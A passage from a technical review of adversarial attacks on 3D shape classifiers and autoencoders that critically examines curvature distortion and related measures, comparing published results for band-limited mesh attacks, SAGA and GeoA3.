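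A finer mesh does not always make the curvature estimate more accurate, either. On a sphere, a vertex with six evenly spaced neighbours gets the correct mean curvature. With five, the formula overestimates it by 15 per cent, and with seven it underestimates it by 8 per cent. These errors come from how the method divides each triangle's area among its corners, and they do not shrink as the triangles get smaller. Since a mesh attack keeps the connectivity, the same error affects the curvature values before and after the attack, and it cancels where the shape hasn't changed. It would not cancel if someone reconstructed a new mesh from the altered points.

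### Large changes with a score of zero

Moving or rotating the whole object leaves its mean curvature unchanged, so the score is zero. This seems to match how a person would judge the shape, but such a motion can fool a classifier. Mariani and colleagues found that their targeted attack sometimes let the shape drift, which caused misclassifications because the network was sensitive to position. They added a penalty that keeps the centre of the mesh near its original position. Ben-Shlomo and Men instead trained their classifier on shifted and rotated shapes. Without such a precaution, an attack could fool the classifier only by changing the object's position and still get a perfect curvature score.

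The score can also be zero when the shape itself changes. A catenoid is the surface that a soap film forms between two parallel rings, and a helicoid is a spiral ramp. If one cuts a catenoid open along one side, one can bend it smoothly into part of a helicoid. With the waist of the catenoid at radius 1, the two surfaces have the formulas

$$(\cosh v \cos u,\; \cosh v \sin u,\; v) \quad\text{and}\quad (\sinh v \sin u,\; -\sinh v \cos u,\; u),$$

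and points with the same u and v match. The waist of the catenoid, a circle with a circumference of about 6.3, becomes a straight line of the same length. Some of its points move more than three times the radius of the waist. Yet both surfaces, and all those in between, have a mean curvature of zero everywhere, because at each point they bend equally in opposite directions.

Other penalties also fail here. Kang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TPAM*, limit the distortion of a mesh through its edge lengths, the normals of its triangles, and the position of each vertex relative to the average of its neighbours. Stolik and colleagues use the same three kinds of term and add one for displacement. Bending the catenoid into a helicoid preserves all lengths along the surface and the normal at every point. On a fine, regular mesh, all three of Kang and colleagues' penalties would therefore be close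 to zero. A displacement limit would detect the change.

An attacker could not turn a whole body into another in this way, because no closed surface has zero mean curvature everywhere. Stretching is a more practical concern. If the capsule described earlier becomes 20 per cent longer but keeps its radius, the mean curvature is still 5 everywhere on the cylinder and 10 everywhere on the hemispheres. If the vertices move with the stretch, the score is zero. Arms and legs are roughly cylindrical, so lengthening them would add little to the score, although it changes a person's proportions.

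Results from Stolik and colleagues fit this explanation. Their attack on animal shapes had the lowest curvature distortion, 7.18, when it penalised changes in normals and in the vertices' positions relative to their neighbours. Adding a penalty on edge lengths raised it to 7.78. They kept the edge penalty because it counteracts stretching and inflation, which the penalty on normals can't prevent. The edge penalty also brought the autoencoder's output closer to the intended shape. If they had judged the attack only by its input's curvature distortion, they would have dropped this penalty.

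### Spikes, maxima and percentiles

Averaging hides damage that affects few vertices. If an attacker pulls one vertex out of a flat part of a mesh with 7,000 vertices and an area of 1, the mean curvature changes only at that vertex and its six neighbours. The table shows the unsigned values from the cotangent formula.

| Height of the spike | Change at the tip | Largest change at any vertex | Average over the mesh |
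|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 12 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 0.011 | 67 | 67 | 0.022 |
| 0.14 | 11 | 43 | 0.038 |

The tallest spike is half as long as the radius of a ball with the same surface area, and anyone would see it, but it adds less than 0.04 to the score. Even an infinitely tall spike would add only about 0.05. The barely visible noise in the previous example scored 1.0 on a mesh of this size.

The change in estimated mean curvature at the tip first rises with the height of the spike and then falls. It falls because the formula divides by a third of the area of the triangles on the sides of the spike, and this area grows as the spike gets taller. For a spike much taller than an edge, the estimated mean curvature at the tip is about 1.5 divided by the height.

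Reporting the largest change as well as the average would expose all but the smallest of these spikes. Noise that gives an average of 1.0 typically gives a maximum of about 5, well below the 67 and 43 in the table. But the maximum depends on a single vertex, so one badly shaped triangle can determine it. It also drops between the second spike and the third, so it can't rank spikes by severity. A limit on displacement, or the Hausdorff distance, handles tall spikes better.

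A high percentile is more stable than the maximum. The 99th percentile excludes the worst 70 of 7,000 vertices, so it would miss a single spike. It would detect a crumpled ear or hand that contains several per cent of the vertices, which an average over the whole body can hide. The average, the 99th percentile and the maximum together would show whether a low average means a small change everywhere or a large change in one place. The papers that use curvature distortion summarise each shape by its average and show the variation across its surface only as coloured heatmaps.

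None of these summaries takes into account where on the object a change occurs. Kang and colleagues criticise limits on the largest distortion for this reason, because they expect a perturbation to be less noticeable in fine detail, such as hair, than on a flat board. Curvature distortion often gives more weight to changes in fine detail. Making a finger with a radius of 8 millimetres 5 per cent thicker lowers its mean curvature from 62.5 to 59.5 per metre, while making a torso with a radius of 15 centimetres 5 per cent thicker lowers it from 3.33 to 3.17. The change to the finger counts almost 19 times as much at each vertex, although the finger's surface moves only 0.4 millimetres and the torso's moves 7.5. Dividing each difference by the original curvature would make the two equal, but the result would be unstable wherever the surface is nearly flat.

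## Smooth attacks on meshes and the case for curvature distortion

Most researchers who score attacks by curvature distortion also design their attacks to be smooth. Mariani and colleagues point out that small shifts of single points are hard to see in a point cloud but become obvious once a renderer draws the surface between the points. They therefore look for displacements that are both small and smooth, which they expect people to overlook. The case for curvature distortion also depends on people overlooking smooth displacements, and it is weaker if smooth attacks get low scores simply because they were designed to be smooth.

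### The band-limited attack

The attack of Mariani and colleagues restricts the displacement V of the vertices to

$$V = \Phi v .$$

The k columns of Φ are the smoothest vibration patterns of the original surface, and v has k rows and three columns, one for each coordinate. With k = 40, the attacker optimises 120 numbers, compared with 21,000 for an unrestricted attack on a mesh of 7,000 vertices. These 120 numbers can't make neighbouring vertices jitter against each other. By Weyl's law, the roughest permitted pattern on a surface of area 1 has a wavelength of about 0.28, or 35 to 40 centimetres on an adult's body. Fine details of the original survive because the attack adds a smooth change to the shape rather than smoothing the shape itself.

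The targeted version follows Carlini and Wagner's scheme, including the search for the smallest constant that yields the chosen label. But instead of the displacement's norm, it penalises changes in the distances between nearby vertices:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \big( \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert - \lVert x'_i - x'_j \rVert \big)^2 .$$

On a mesh, N(i) contains the vertices within three edges of vertex i. On a point cloud, it contains the nearest 1 per cent of the points. Moving two neighbours by the same vector adds nothing to the penalty, so an arm can swing as a rigid piece and be penalised only around the shoulder.

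This penalty does little against small bumps. If a vertex on a flat patch rises by 0.001 while its neighbours, 0.013 away, stay still, its distance to each of them grows by only 0.00004. Stretching an edge by 0.001 within the surface increases the penalty almost 700 times as much. The band limit therefore has to suppress most of the roughness. Ben-Shlomo and Men had this problem when they trained a network to produce attacks without a band limit. The neighbour penalty reduced the spikes, but the shapes still looked unnatural.

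The untargeted version uses the gradient-sign method. After each step, it keeps only the part of the total displacement that the 40 patterns can express, then pulls back any vertex that has moved more than three edge lengths. Because it pulls vertices back last, it could leave a crease, for example at the wrist if only the hand has moved too far. Mariani and colleagues also tried applying the gradient signs directly to the coefficients in v. This worked badly because it changes every coefficient by the same amount, even though some affect the shape more than others.

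They compared each of the two versions with the plain attack it was based on. In each cell of the following table, the first value is for the plain attack and the second is for the band-limited one.

| Dataset and goal | Success (%) | Average displacement | Curvature distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAUST, targeted | 63.8 / 100 | 0.043 / 0.062 | 21.6 / 3.05 |
| CoMA, targeted | 89 / 94 | 0.0031 / 0.0085 | 9.95 / 3.30 |
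| SMAL, targeted | 100 / 100 | 0.015 / 0.036 | 5.05 / 2.51 |
| FAUST, untargeted | 100 / 88.8 | 0.058 / 0.039 | 28.0 / 10.3 |
| CoMA, untargeted | 72 / 77 | 0.0087 / 0.0086 | 39.2 / 4.82 |
| SMAL, untargeted | 100 / 100 | 0.058 / 0.077 | 23.4 / 13.9 |

The band-limited attack has the lower curvature distortion in all six comparisons and the larger displacement in four. Its gain in success is largest for targeted attacks on FAUST, where the unrestricted attack succeeds 63.8 per cent of the time. An unrestricted attack can produce every displacement that a band-limited one can, so its lower success rate must reflect a poor search or its different penalty. The unrestricted targeted attack penalises the size of the displacement, while the band-limited one penalises changes in neighbour distances, and each does well on the measure closest to its own penalty.

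The comparison is cleaner for the untargeted attacks on CoMA, where displacements and success rates are almost equal and the band limit cuts the curvature distortion to an eighth.

### More patterns, and training against the attack

Mariani and colleagues varied k from 20 to 100 in targeted attacks on faces and animals. As k grew, the attack fooled the network more often and the curvature distortion rose, while the average displacement fell. They say displacement fell because rough changes can fool a classifier by moving fewer points. In one example using a body, 10 patterns were too few to change the label, while larger numbers distorted the head and lengthened the fingers. They chose 40 after this study, so they used curvature distortion both to tune the attack and to evaluate it.

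The changes often concentrate on a recognisable part of the body. Some attacks mainly turn the head, for instance, although neither the network nor the attack has any information about body parts.

For adversarial training, Mariani and colleagues added altered shapes with their correct labels to the training data and then attacked the retrained networks. Each cell gives the values before and after retraining.

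| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered shapes (%) | Success of targeted attack (%) | Average displacement | Curvature distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMA | 96.6 / 99.3 | 94 / 80 | 0.0085 / 0.014 | 3.30 / 4.36 |
| SMAL | 98.2 / 99.5 | 100 / 87.5 | 0.036 / 0.077 | 2.51 / 6.21 |
| FAUST | 90.1 / 94.2 | 100 / 96.6 | 0.060 / 0.045 | 3.05 / 3.18 |

Retraining helped the networks on ordinary shapes, perhaps because the altered bodies and animals served as extra examples in small datasets. It was a weak defence, especially on FAUST, where the attack still nearly always succeeded. On faces and animals, the attack also had to distort the shape more, by both measures. On FAUST, the displacement fell by a quarter but the curvature distortion rose slightly, so whether retraining made attacks there more conspicuous depends on which measure is trusted.

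### One change for many shapes

Rampini and colleagues base their universal attack on perturbing the eigenvalues of the Laplace-Beltrami operator. Every surface has a list of these eigenvalues, and the list stays the same when an animal changes its pose without stretching. They couldn't use a table of vertex displacements because adding it to another shape requires a correspondence between the two, and a displacement that suits a standing horse may not suit a galloping one.

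Let σ(X) be the first 60 eigenvalues of shape X. The attack looks for one list of 60 relative changes, ρ, that all shapes share, and a separate smooth displacement for each shape, built from 20 patterns with coefficients $\alpha_i$. It minimises

$$\sum_i \big\lVert \sigma(X_i)(1+\rho) - \sigma(X_i + \Phi_i \alpha_i) \big\rVert^2 + c\, A(X_i, \alpha_i),$$

where the penalty A falls as the network moves away from the correct label and stops falling once the error is clear enough. If the fifth entry of ρ is 0.02, a horse whose fifth eigenvalue is 50 has to deform until it is 51, and one with 60 until it is 61.2. Finding ρ for 15 shapes takes about an hour.

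The universal attack fooled a spectral mesh network on 100 per cent of the animals and 91.7 per cent of the faces, and PointNet on 93.3 per cent of the animals and 100 per cent of the faces. To attack a new shape, one multiplies its eigenvalues by 1 + ρ and looks for a smooth displacement that produces the new values. This step doesn't use the classifier, yet it fooled PointNet on 80.8 per cent of unseen faces and the mesh network on 49.2 per cent. Rampini and colleagues could not find a single ρ that worked for both faces and animals, which have very different eigenvalues.

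The formula contains no term for the size of ρ or of the displacements. Rampini and colleagues argue that matching the eigenvalues limits the change implicitly, because a small change to a surface changes its eigenvalues only a little. But bending an arm without stretching it changes none of the eigenvalues, however far the hand moves, so matching them does not guarantee small displacements. The results on animals fit this objection. On the mesh network, the universal attack had almost the same curvature distortion as the targeted attack of Mariani and colleagues (2.49 against 2.51), but its average displacement was 2.5 times as large, if the two groups scaled their shapes alike.

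The claim that average displacement is probably a poor guide to noticeability comes from a test on PointNet with animal shapes, in which Rampini and colleagues varied the number of patterns available for each displacement. With the number of eigenvalues fixed at 60, going from 15 to 30 patterns gave these results:

| Patterns per displacement | Success (%) | Average displacement | Curvature distortion |
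|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 86.7 | 0.083 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 93.3 | 0.074 | 1.35 |
| 30 | 98.3 | 0.070 | 2.16 |

The two measures rank the attacks in opposite orders, so at most one ranking can match what people notice, and the table alone isn't enough to tell which. The trend in displacement is also less regular than this excerpt suggests, since with 90 eigenvalues the displacement was 0.070, 0.075 and 0.072.

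### SAGA, an attack on autoencoders

SAGA, an attack by Stolik and colleagues, slightly alters a face so that an autoencoder rebuilds another person's face, or a horse so that the autoencoder rebuilds a leopard. The attack minimises the distance between the autoencoder's output and the target shape, plus several penalties on the change to the input.

The attack by Stolik and colleagues uses many more patterns than the attacks on classifiers. It uses the first 500 for faces and the first 2,000 for animals, on meshes with about 3,900 vertices. By Weyl's law, a pattern near number 2,000 on such a mesh has waves little more than two edges long, so the limit for animals excludes only the finest ripples. Most of the perturbation still lies in the low frequencies, where the shapes have most of their content. To save time, Stolik and colleagues also use one shared set of patterns for a whole dataset,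 a weighted combination of the patterns of several shapes. This cuts the time for a face from 29.3 to 2.4 seconds but raises the average curvature distortion from 9.48 to 12.74.

For comparison, they adapted an earlier attack on point-cloud autoencoders by Lang and colleagues, which moves vertices freely and penalises only the Chamfer distance. Its average curvature distortion was 40.17 on faces and 19.64 on animals, compared with 12.74 and 7.78 for SAGA. SAGA's outputs were also closer to their targets. A classifier gave SAGA's rebuilt faces the target's identity in 99.3 per cent of cases and its rebuilt animals the target's species in 67.0 per cent, compared with 96.2 and 46.7 per cent for the other attack.

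Stolik and colleagues then trained a separate small network for each attack to tell altered shapes from originals. In each run, they left one person or species out of the training data and tested the detector on it. On faces, the detector was right 98.6 per cent of the time for the point-cloud attack and 53.7 per cent for SAGA, where guessing would give 50. On animals, the rates were 90.9 and 49.8 per cent. The point-cloud attack's jitter presumably looks much the same on every face, so a detector can recognise it on a face it has never seen. SAGA's changes are harder to detect because a slightly longer nose, for example, could be a natural difference between people.

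This test suggests that smooth changes can be hard to distinguish from the natural variation of faces and animals, which matters for automated screening. It is weaker evidence about detectors in general, because the network was simple and read a list of raw coordinates. A network that computed frequencies or curvature might have done better.

Filtering out high frequencies also seems a poor defence against SAGA. Stolik and colleagues trained an autoencoder on smoothed shapes and report that the attack remained highly effective, but they show only one example and give no success rate. Their explanation is plausible for faces, where the attack changes the broad form that a filter has to preserve.

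An autoencoder can remove smooth perturbations that an attacker designed for another network. When Stolik and colleagues used Rampini and colleagues' method to alter animal shapes, 86 per cent of the altered shapes fooled the classifier. After the shapes passed through the autoencoder, only 1.6 per cent did. The autoencoder rebuilt something close to the original animal, perhaps because it had learned to reproduce only familiar shapes.

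### Smoothness for other purposes

Newer attacks also use smooth deformation for reasons other than appearance. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* deforms whole shapes partly to make attacks transfer between networks and withstand defences.

*Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) describes an attack on robots that learn to handle objects in simulation. A simulated object has a visual mesh for display and a collision mesh, which the physics engine uses to compute contacts. The attacker moves a few chosen vertices, called handles, spreads their movement smoothly over the remaining vertices, and substitutes the result for the collision mesh. A gradient-free search adjusts the handles until the robot fails more often. The attack leaves the visual mesh unchanged, so the deformation would not show on screen. The purpose of smoothness here is to keep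 the mesh valid for the physics engine, and low curvature distortion would be weak evidence that the tampering is hard to discover.

### The argument from smoothness

For classifiers of bodies, faces and animals, Mariani and colleagues say that the noticeability of an attack is closely related to its smoothness, and they use curvature distortion to measure noticeability. Their reasoning can be set out as follows:

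1. People overlook smooth changes to a surface more easily than rough ones.
2. Curvature distortion is low for smooth changes and high for rough ones.
3. An attack with a lower curvature distortion is therefore harder to notice.

The conclusion follows only if the attacks being compared are alike in everything else people notice, such as how far and where the surface moves. The untargeted attacks on CoMA come close to meeting this condition, because their average displacements are nearly equal. The targeted attacks on FAUST do not, because the band limit cuts curvature distortion to a seventh but increases displacement by 44 per cent. No one has measured how much extra displacement a given gain in smoothness can offset.

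People plausibly overlook smooth changes to things that bend. Mariani and colleagues say that a slight change in volume or a little more bending is hard to see, especially without the original for comparison. They support this with pictures, but two of them show the opposite, because the displacements are smooth and fool the network while the results look unnatural. Stolik and colleagues likewise show a SAGA face with visible deformations. Mariani and colleagues also exclude rigid objects, which people don't expect to bend freely. For example, a table leg with a gentle, smooth curve still looks wrong.

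Where a change is made may matter as much as how smooth it is. According to *EIA* (2025), a paper on attacking point clouds, people tolerate changes near an object's edges, where the surface turns abruptly, better than changes on flat regions, so its attack concentrates on those edges. Belder, Yefet and colleagues (2022), in *Random Walks for Adversarial Meshes*, modify some regions of a mesh more than others and describe the result as barely visible to the naked eye. Mariani and colleagues suggest controlling where the change occurs by multiplying the displacement by the surface's curvature or by its inverse. The first option would favour sharply curved regions and the second flat ones, and the argument from smoothness gives no reason to prefer either.

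The link between curvature distortion and roughness is firmer, because it follows from the formula for the change in mean curvature. But the score grows with both the eigenvalue and the displacement, so it measures size as well as roughness. On a surface of area 1, an average displacement of 0.06 in a pattern with eigenvalue 100 scores about 3, and so does a displacement of 0.006 in a pattern with eigenvalue 1,000. On an adult's body, the first is a sway of about 8 centimetres and the second a ripple of about 8 millimetres. Scoring them the same assumes that people would find them equally noticeable, which nobody has checked.

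Dividing the score by the average displacement gives a rough measure of frequency alone. The band limit lowers this ratio from about 500 to 49 for the targeted attacks on FAUST, but only from 480 to 264 for the untargeted ones. Stolik and colleagues don't report average displacement, so readers can't calculate the ratio for SAGA or tell how much of its advantage comes from smoother changes and how much from smaller ones.

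### Whether smooth attacks could score badly

A band limit itself lowers the score, so a sceptic can object that band-limited attacks were bound to score lower than unrestricted ones. Stolik and colleagues provide the best evidence on this point, because they varied the penalties and the band limit separately. The table gives their results on faces. In both columns, lower values are better for the attacker.

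| What the attacker may change | Penalties | Distortion of the input | Distortion of the output from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 smoothest patterns | position relative to neighbours | 10.99 | 9.80 |
| 500 smoothest patterns | edge lengths | 19.91 | 15.52 |
| 500 smoothest patterns | displacement, weighted by vertex density | 54.31 | 10.67 |
| 500 smoothest patterns | all three (SAGA) | 12.74 | 9.59 |
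| every vertex freely | all three | 11.06 | 8.38 |
| every vertex freely | Chamfer distance (point-cloud attack) | 40.17 | 10.67 |

With the same 500 patterns, the score ranges from 10.99 to 54.31. The highest value is well above that of the unrestricted point-cloud attack, so a band limit this wide doesn't guarantee a low score. A low score doesn't require the limit either, because with SAGA's penalties, an attack that moves every vertex freely does better than SAGA in both columns. On animals, though, free movement raises the distortion of the input from 7.78 to 9.46 but brings the output closer to its target. Stolik and colleagues still prefer the patterns, mainly because the attack then optimises 1,500 numbers instead of 11,793.

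A narrower band limit restricts the score more, but attacks limited to 40 patterns can still score differently. On FAUST, Mariani and colleagues' untargeted attack scored 10.3 and their targeted attack scored 3.05, although the targeted attack moved the vertices farther. Ben-Shlomo and Men saw a larger spread among the attacks they generated on FAUST shapes. The values below are for their test shapes.

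| Band limit | Penalties | Average displacement | Change in edge lengths (× 10⁻⁴) | Curvature distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | neighbour distances | 0.171 | 4.5 | 3.96 |
| yes | neighbour distances, with centred inputs | 0.193 | 4.6 | 5.14 |
| yes | neighbour distances and displacement | 0.115 | 7.2 | 24.85 |
| no | neighbour distances and edge lengths | 0.053 | 3.9 | 30.21 |
| no | neighbour distances | 0.068 | 4.3 | 10.11 |
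| no | neighbour distances and roughness | 0.062 | 3.9 | 11.17 |

A band-limited perturbation can have a score near 25 if the displacement is large. For example, with 40 patterns on a shape of area 1, an average displacement of 0.1 in the roughest pattern would produce about that score.

Ben-Shlomo and Men thought the shapes in the first row looked best and those in the third row looked far from natural. Average displacement ranks these two rows in the wrong order, and Ben-Shlomo and Men concluded that only curvature distortion clearly reflected the difference. The change in edge lengths also ranks the three band-limited runs correctly, although the gap is smaller. It fails on the fourth row, where the attack penalised edge lengths directly and still produced unnatural shapes. This is the most direct comparison of curvature distortion with appearance in any of these papers, but it consists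 of two students' impressions of a few runs, which they had selected partly by appearance. The attacks also mostly failed to fool the network on test shapes.

The objection is therefore wrong about band limits, but a broader version of it holds. The penalty that brought SAGA's score on faces down to 10.99 measures how much the attack changes each vertex's offset from the average of its neighbours. On a regular mesh with edge length ρ, the mean-curvature vector is this offset multiplied by $2/\rho^2$, so the penalty is, up to a constant, the average squared change in that vector. An attack that minimises the penalty is bound to do well on curvature distortion. SAGA's low score shows that the optimisation worked, but it isn't independent evidence that people would miss the change.

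Results from SAGA's detector are closer to independent evidence, since the detector doesn't use curvature. Across the two attacks and two datasets, detection accuracy rises with the curvature distortion score: 49.8 per cent at 7.78, 53.7 at 12.74, 90.9 at 19.64 and 98.6 at 40.17. But with only four points from two kinds of shape, other differences between the attacks could explain the pattern. Stolik and colleagues didn't report a detector test for the attack that moves every vertex freely, which scores 11.06. That attack should be about as hard to detect as SAGA if curvature distortion tracks detectability, but easier to detect if the restriction to smooth patterns is what matters.

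Wen and colleagues' attack has a curvature penalty but no band limit, so it could visibly damage a shape while keeping curvature distortion fairly low. Mariani and colleagues show that, with default settings, it preserves hands, noses and toes poorly, whereas their own attack keeps them intact. Here too there is a gap in the comparison, because they don't report curvature distortion for these shapes. A high value would have supported using the score to measure noticeability, while a low value would have been evidence against it.

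Neither test would replace asking people how similar two objects look. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that research on 3D shapes, unlike research on images, had no measure of this perceived similarity. Curvature distortion could serve as one only after researchers compare it with viewers' judgements.

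## Estimating curvature change on point clouds

The mesh formula for mean curvature uses the triangles around each vertex. A point cloud has no triangles, and infinitely many surfaces pass through the same finite set of points. For example, a flat sheet and a corrugated sheet can both pass through every point of a regular flat grid. Estimating curvature at a point therefore requires choosing which other points belong to the same piece of surface and assuming that the surface is smooth between them.

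The curvature estimate depends on the size of this neighbourhood. Small measurement errors look like curvature when there are very few neighbours, while using many averages away real detail and may include points from another part of the object. When 1,024 points cover a sphere of radius 1 evenly, the 16 nearest neighbours of a point fill a patch with a radius of about 0.25. On a chair leg with a radius of 0.03, a neighbourhood close to that size wraps around the leg, so the estimate reflects how thin the leg is.

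### The curvature term in GeoA3

Wen and colleagues call their attack GeoA3, for "geometry-aware adversarial attack". To calculate its curvature term, the attack first finds the k nearest neighbours N(p) of each point p in the clean cloud, with k = 16 for clouds of 1,024 points. It then builds a 3 × 3 covariance matrix,

$$C = \sum_{q \in N(p)} (q-p)(q-p)^{\top},$$

which records how far the neighbours spread from p in each direction. Neighbours on a smooth surface spread widely along it and very little across it. The eigenvector of C with the smallest eigenvalue is therefore roughly perpendicular to the surface, and the attack uses it, scaled to length 1, as the normal $n_p$. The curvature estimate is

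$$\kappa(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q \in N(p)} \left| \left\langle \frac{q-p}{\lVert q-p \rVert},\, n_p \right\rangle \right| .$$

Each term is the absolute cosine of the angle between the normal and the direction to one neighbour. It is 0 if the neighbour lies in the tangent plane and 1 if it lies directly above or below p. For example, if the normal points along z and a neighbour lies at (0.12, 0, −0.05) relative to p, the distance is 0.13 and the term is 0.05/0.13, or about 0.38.

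For each point p′ of the altered cloud, the attack looks up the nearest clean point p. It calculates κ′(p′) from the k nearest neighbours of p′ in the altered cloud, but uses the clean normal $n_p$. The penalty is the mean squared difference,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p'} \big(\kappa'(p') - \kappa(p)\big)^2 .$$

Curvature distortion can rise when vertices slide along a surface, even if the surface itself is unchanged. GeoA3 avoids this by comparing the curvature at each perturbed point with the curvature at the nearest point on the clean surface. This matching can fail when a part moves far. For example, if an arm swings against the body, its points may be matched to points on the torso.

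Wen and colleagues reuse the clean normals because the attack can compute them once, in advance. Reusing them also makes the term better at detecting spikes. If one point on the evenly covered unit sphere moves outwards by 0.5, all its neighbours lie far below it and its κ′ is about 0.95. If the attack recomputed the normal with the same covariance formula, the estimate would point sideways, because the neighbours would spread more along the spike than across it, and κ′ would be only about 0.2.

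### What the term measures on simple surfaces

On a sphere of radius r centred at the origin, let p be the top point (0, 0, r) and q a neighbour at distance d. Since both points are at distance r from the centre,

$$d^2 = \lVert q-p \rVert^2 = 2r^2 - 2r q_z, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q_z - r = -\frac{d^2}{2r} .$$

The normal at p points straight up, so its inner product with q − p is $q_z - r$. Dividing the absolute value of this by d, the distance between p and q, gives exactly d/(2r). The mean curvature of the sphere is 1/r, so κ is the mean curvature multiplied by half the average distance to the neighbours, and it therefore depends on sampling density as well as curvature.

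An attacker could exploit κ's dependence on point spacing. Bending a region twice as sharply while halving the spacing between its points leaves κ unchanged. Halving the spacing between points on a sphere halves κ, even though the sphere itself is unchanged.

When n points cover the whole sphere evenly, the average distance to the k nearest is about $\tfrac{4}{3} r\sqrt{k/n}$, so

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{k/n} .$$

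The radius cancels, so with 1,024 points and k = 16, κ is about 0.083 on a sphere of any size. With 4,096 points and the same k, κ would be half that. Wen and colleagues raise k to 32 for 2,048 points and to 64 for 4,096, which keeps the neighbourhood the same size on the surface and κ at about 0.083.

A saddle with principal curvatures 1/r and −1/r has zero mean curvature because the upward and downward bends cancel, but its κ is positive because κ averages absolute values. For a neighbour in direction θ, measured from a principal direction, the term is approximately $d\,\lvert\cos 2\theta\rvert/(2r)$. The average of |cos 2θ| over all directions is 2/π, so κ is about d/(πr), or 64 per cent of its value on the sphere.

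| Surface | Mean curvature | κ for neighbours at distance d |
|---|---|---|
| plane | 0 | 0 |
| cylinder of radius r | 1/(2r) | d/(4r) |
| sphere of radius r | 1/r | d/(2r) |
| saddle with curvatures 1/r and −1/r | 0 | d/(πr) |

The values for the cylinder and the saddle assume small distances and neighbours in all directions. If an attacker warps the flat seat of a chair into a gentle saddle, curvature distortion stays close to zero but κ rises. κ can also stay the same when mean curvature changes. A saddle with principal curvatures of ±1.57/r has the same κ as a sphere of radius r, so changing one into the other would not be penalised if the normals stayed the same.

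The two measures also treat changes of size and orientation differently. Slightly enlarging a sphere changes its mean curvature, but the directions between neighbours stay the same, so the GeoA3 term is zero. Tilting a flat tabletop by 10 degrees leaves its curvature at zero, but the directions between neighbours are no longer all at right angles to the old normals. Each point's κ′ is about 0.11, which gives a squared difference of 0.012. The term therefore penalises this tilt far more than the spike of 0.5, which is half the object's radius and adds only about 0.0007 to the average over the cloud.

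### The full attack and outlier removal

GeoA3 minimises

$$L_{\text{target}} + \beta\,\big(\text{Chamfer} + 0.1\,\text{Hausdorff} + \text{curvature}\big),$$

where the two distances are the squared versions defined above. The loss $L_{\text{target}}$ is the cross-entropy for the class the attacker has chosen. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's penalty, it keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The weight β starts at 2,500, and the attack adjusts it in ten rounds of binary search, with 500 steps in each optimisation.

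Wen and colleagues tested the attack on PointNet with outlier removal, which deletes the points farthest from their neighbours, up to a fixed share. They then left out each geometric term in turn. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still produced the chosen label. The last column gives their geometric regularity score, where lower is better.

| Version | No points deleted | 1% deleted | 5% deleted | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | Regularity |
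|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GeoA3 | 100 | 83.5 | 52.6 | 31.6 | 11.7 | 0.097 |
| Without Chamfer | 100 | 82.2 | 50.1 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 0.102 |
| Without Hausdorff | 100 | 24.5 | 11.7 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 0.159 |
| Without curvature | 100 | 53.9 | 14.9 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 0.106 |

The Chamfer term contributes very little. The Hausdorff term matters most when the defender deletes only 1 or 5 per cent of the points, because those points are the outliers it penalises. When the defender deletes 10 per cent or more, leaving out the curvature term weakens the attack slightly more than leaving out the Hausdorff term. Wen and colleagues explain that the curvature term spreads the perturbation more evenly over the cloud, so the attack depends less on a few points.

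These attacks are targeted, so they count as failures whenever the network does not give the chosen label, even if it gives another wrong one. In untargeted tests in *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*, GeoA3 still made PointNet misclassify 48.0 per cent of shapes after outlier removal.

The regularity score takes a point's k nearest neighbours, averages their distances from the tangent plane at that point, and reports the largest such average in the cloud:

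$$R(P) = \max_{p \in P} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q \in N(p)} \lVert q - \mathrm{proj}_{T_p}\, q \rVert .$$

Wen and colleagues describe the score as an approximate stand-in for the highest curvature. But it is computed only from the altered cloud, so an object with sharp corners scores high even before an attack. By a rough calculation, the corner of an unaltered cube that just fits inside the unit ball scores about 0.07. The score also responds mostly to outliers. Leaving out the Hausdorff term raises it by 64 per cent, compared with only 9 per cent for the curvature term.

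Earlier attacks did much worse under this defence. When the defender deleted 1 per cent of the points, the success rate fell to 1.4 per cent for the point-moving attack of Xiang and colleagues and to 23.8 per cent for the kNN attack. But part of GeoA3's advantage comes from its loss. With Carlini and Wagner's penalty in place of cross-entropy, its success rate was 78.6 per cent after 1 per cent deletion but only 4.4 per cent after 20 per cent deletion, compared with 8.1 per cent for the kNN attack. The regularity score improved to 0.082 with this penalty, so the more aggressive cross-entropy loss gets some of its strength from making shapes rougher. Using cross-entropy in Xiang and colleagues' attack hardly helped, which suggests that the geometric terms are necessary too.

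The results depend only slightly on the number of points, as long as k grows with it. With 10 per cent of the points deleted, the success rate was 31.6 per cent for clouds of 1,024 points, 28.0 for 2,048 and 22.3 for 4,096.

### Minimising the term directly

The GeoA3 curvature term is also one of the four measures in Eidos, the attack by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues. On PointNet, its value depended on what Eidos minimised:

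| What Eidos minimises | Curvature term (× 10⁻²) |
|---|---|
| Total L2 | 0.12 |
| Chamfer | 0.16 |
| Hausdorff | 0.35 |
| Curvature | 0.20 |
| Hausdorff and curvature | 0.17 |
| L2 and curvature | 0.09 |
| All four | 0.11 |

Minimising the curvature term alone gives a worse curvature score than minimising L2 alone. A likely reason is that reducing the L2 norm moves every point straight back towards its original position, where all the measures are zero. The curvature term, however, is small for many clouds that differ from the original, and it can jump when a point gains a new neighbour or a new nearest clean point, so a search that follows its gradient can easily stop before it reaches the minimum. Adding the L2 norm fixes this and gives the lowest curvature score in the table.

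Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that the Hausdorff and curvature terms conflict. The version that minimised one had the worst score on the other. GeoA3 penalises both, yet on PointNet its curvature term was 0.36, higher than the 0.27 of SI-Adv, which has no curvature penalty. On DGCNN, GeoA3 had the lower curvature term, at 0.23 compared with 1.02 for SI-Adv. A curvature penalty therefore doesn't guarantee a low curvature score, and a ranking on one network may not hold on another.

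### The cage-based attack and its five measures

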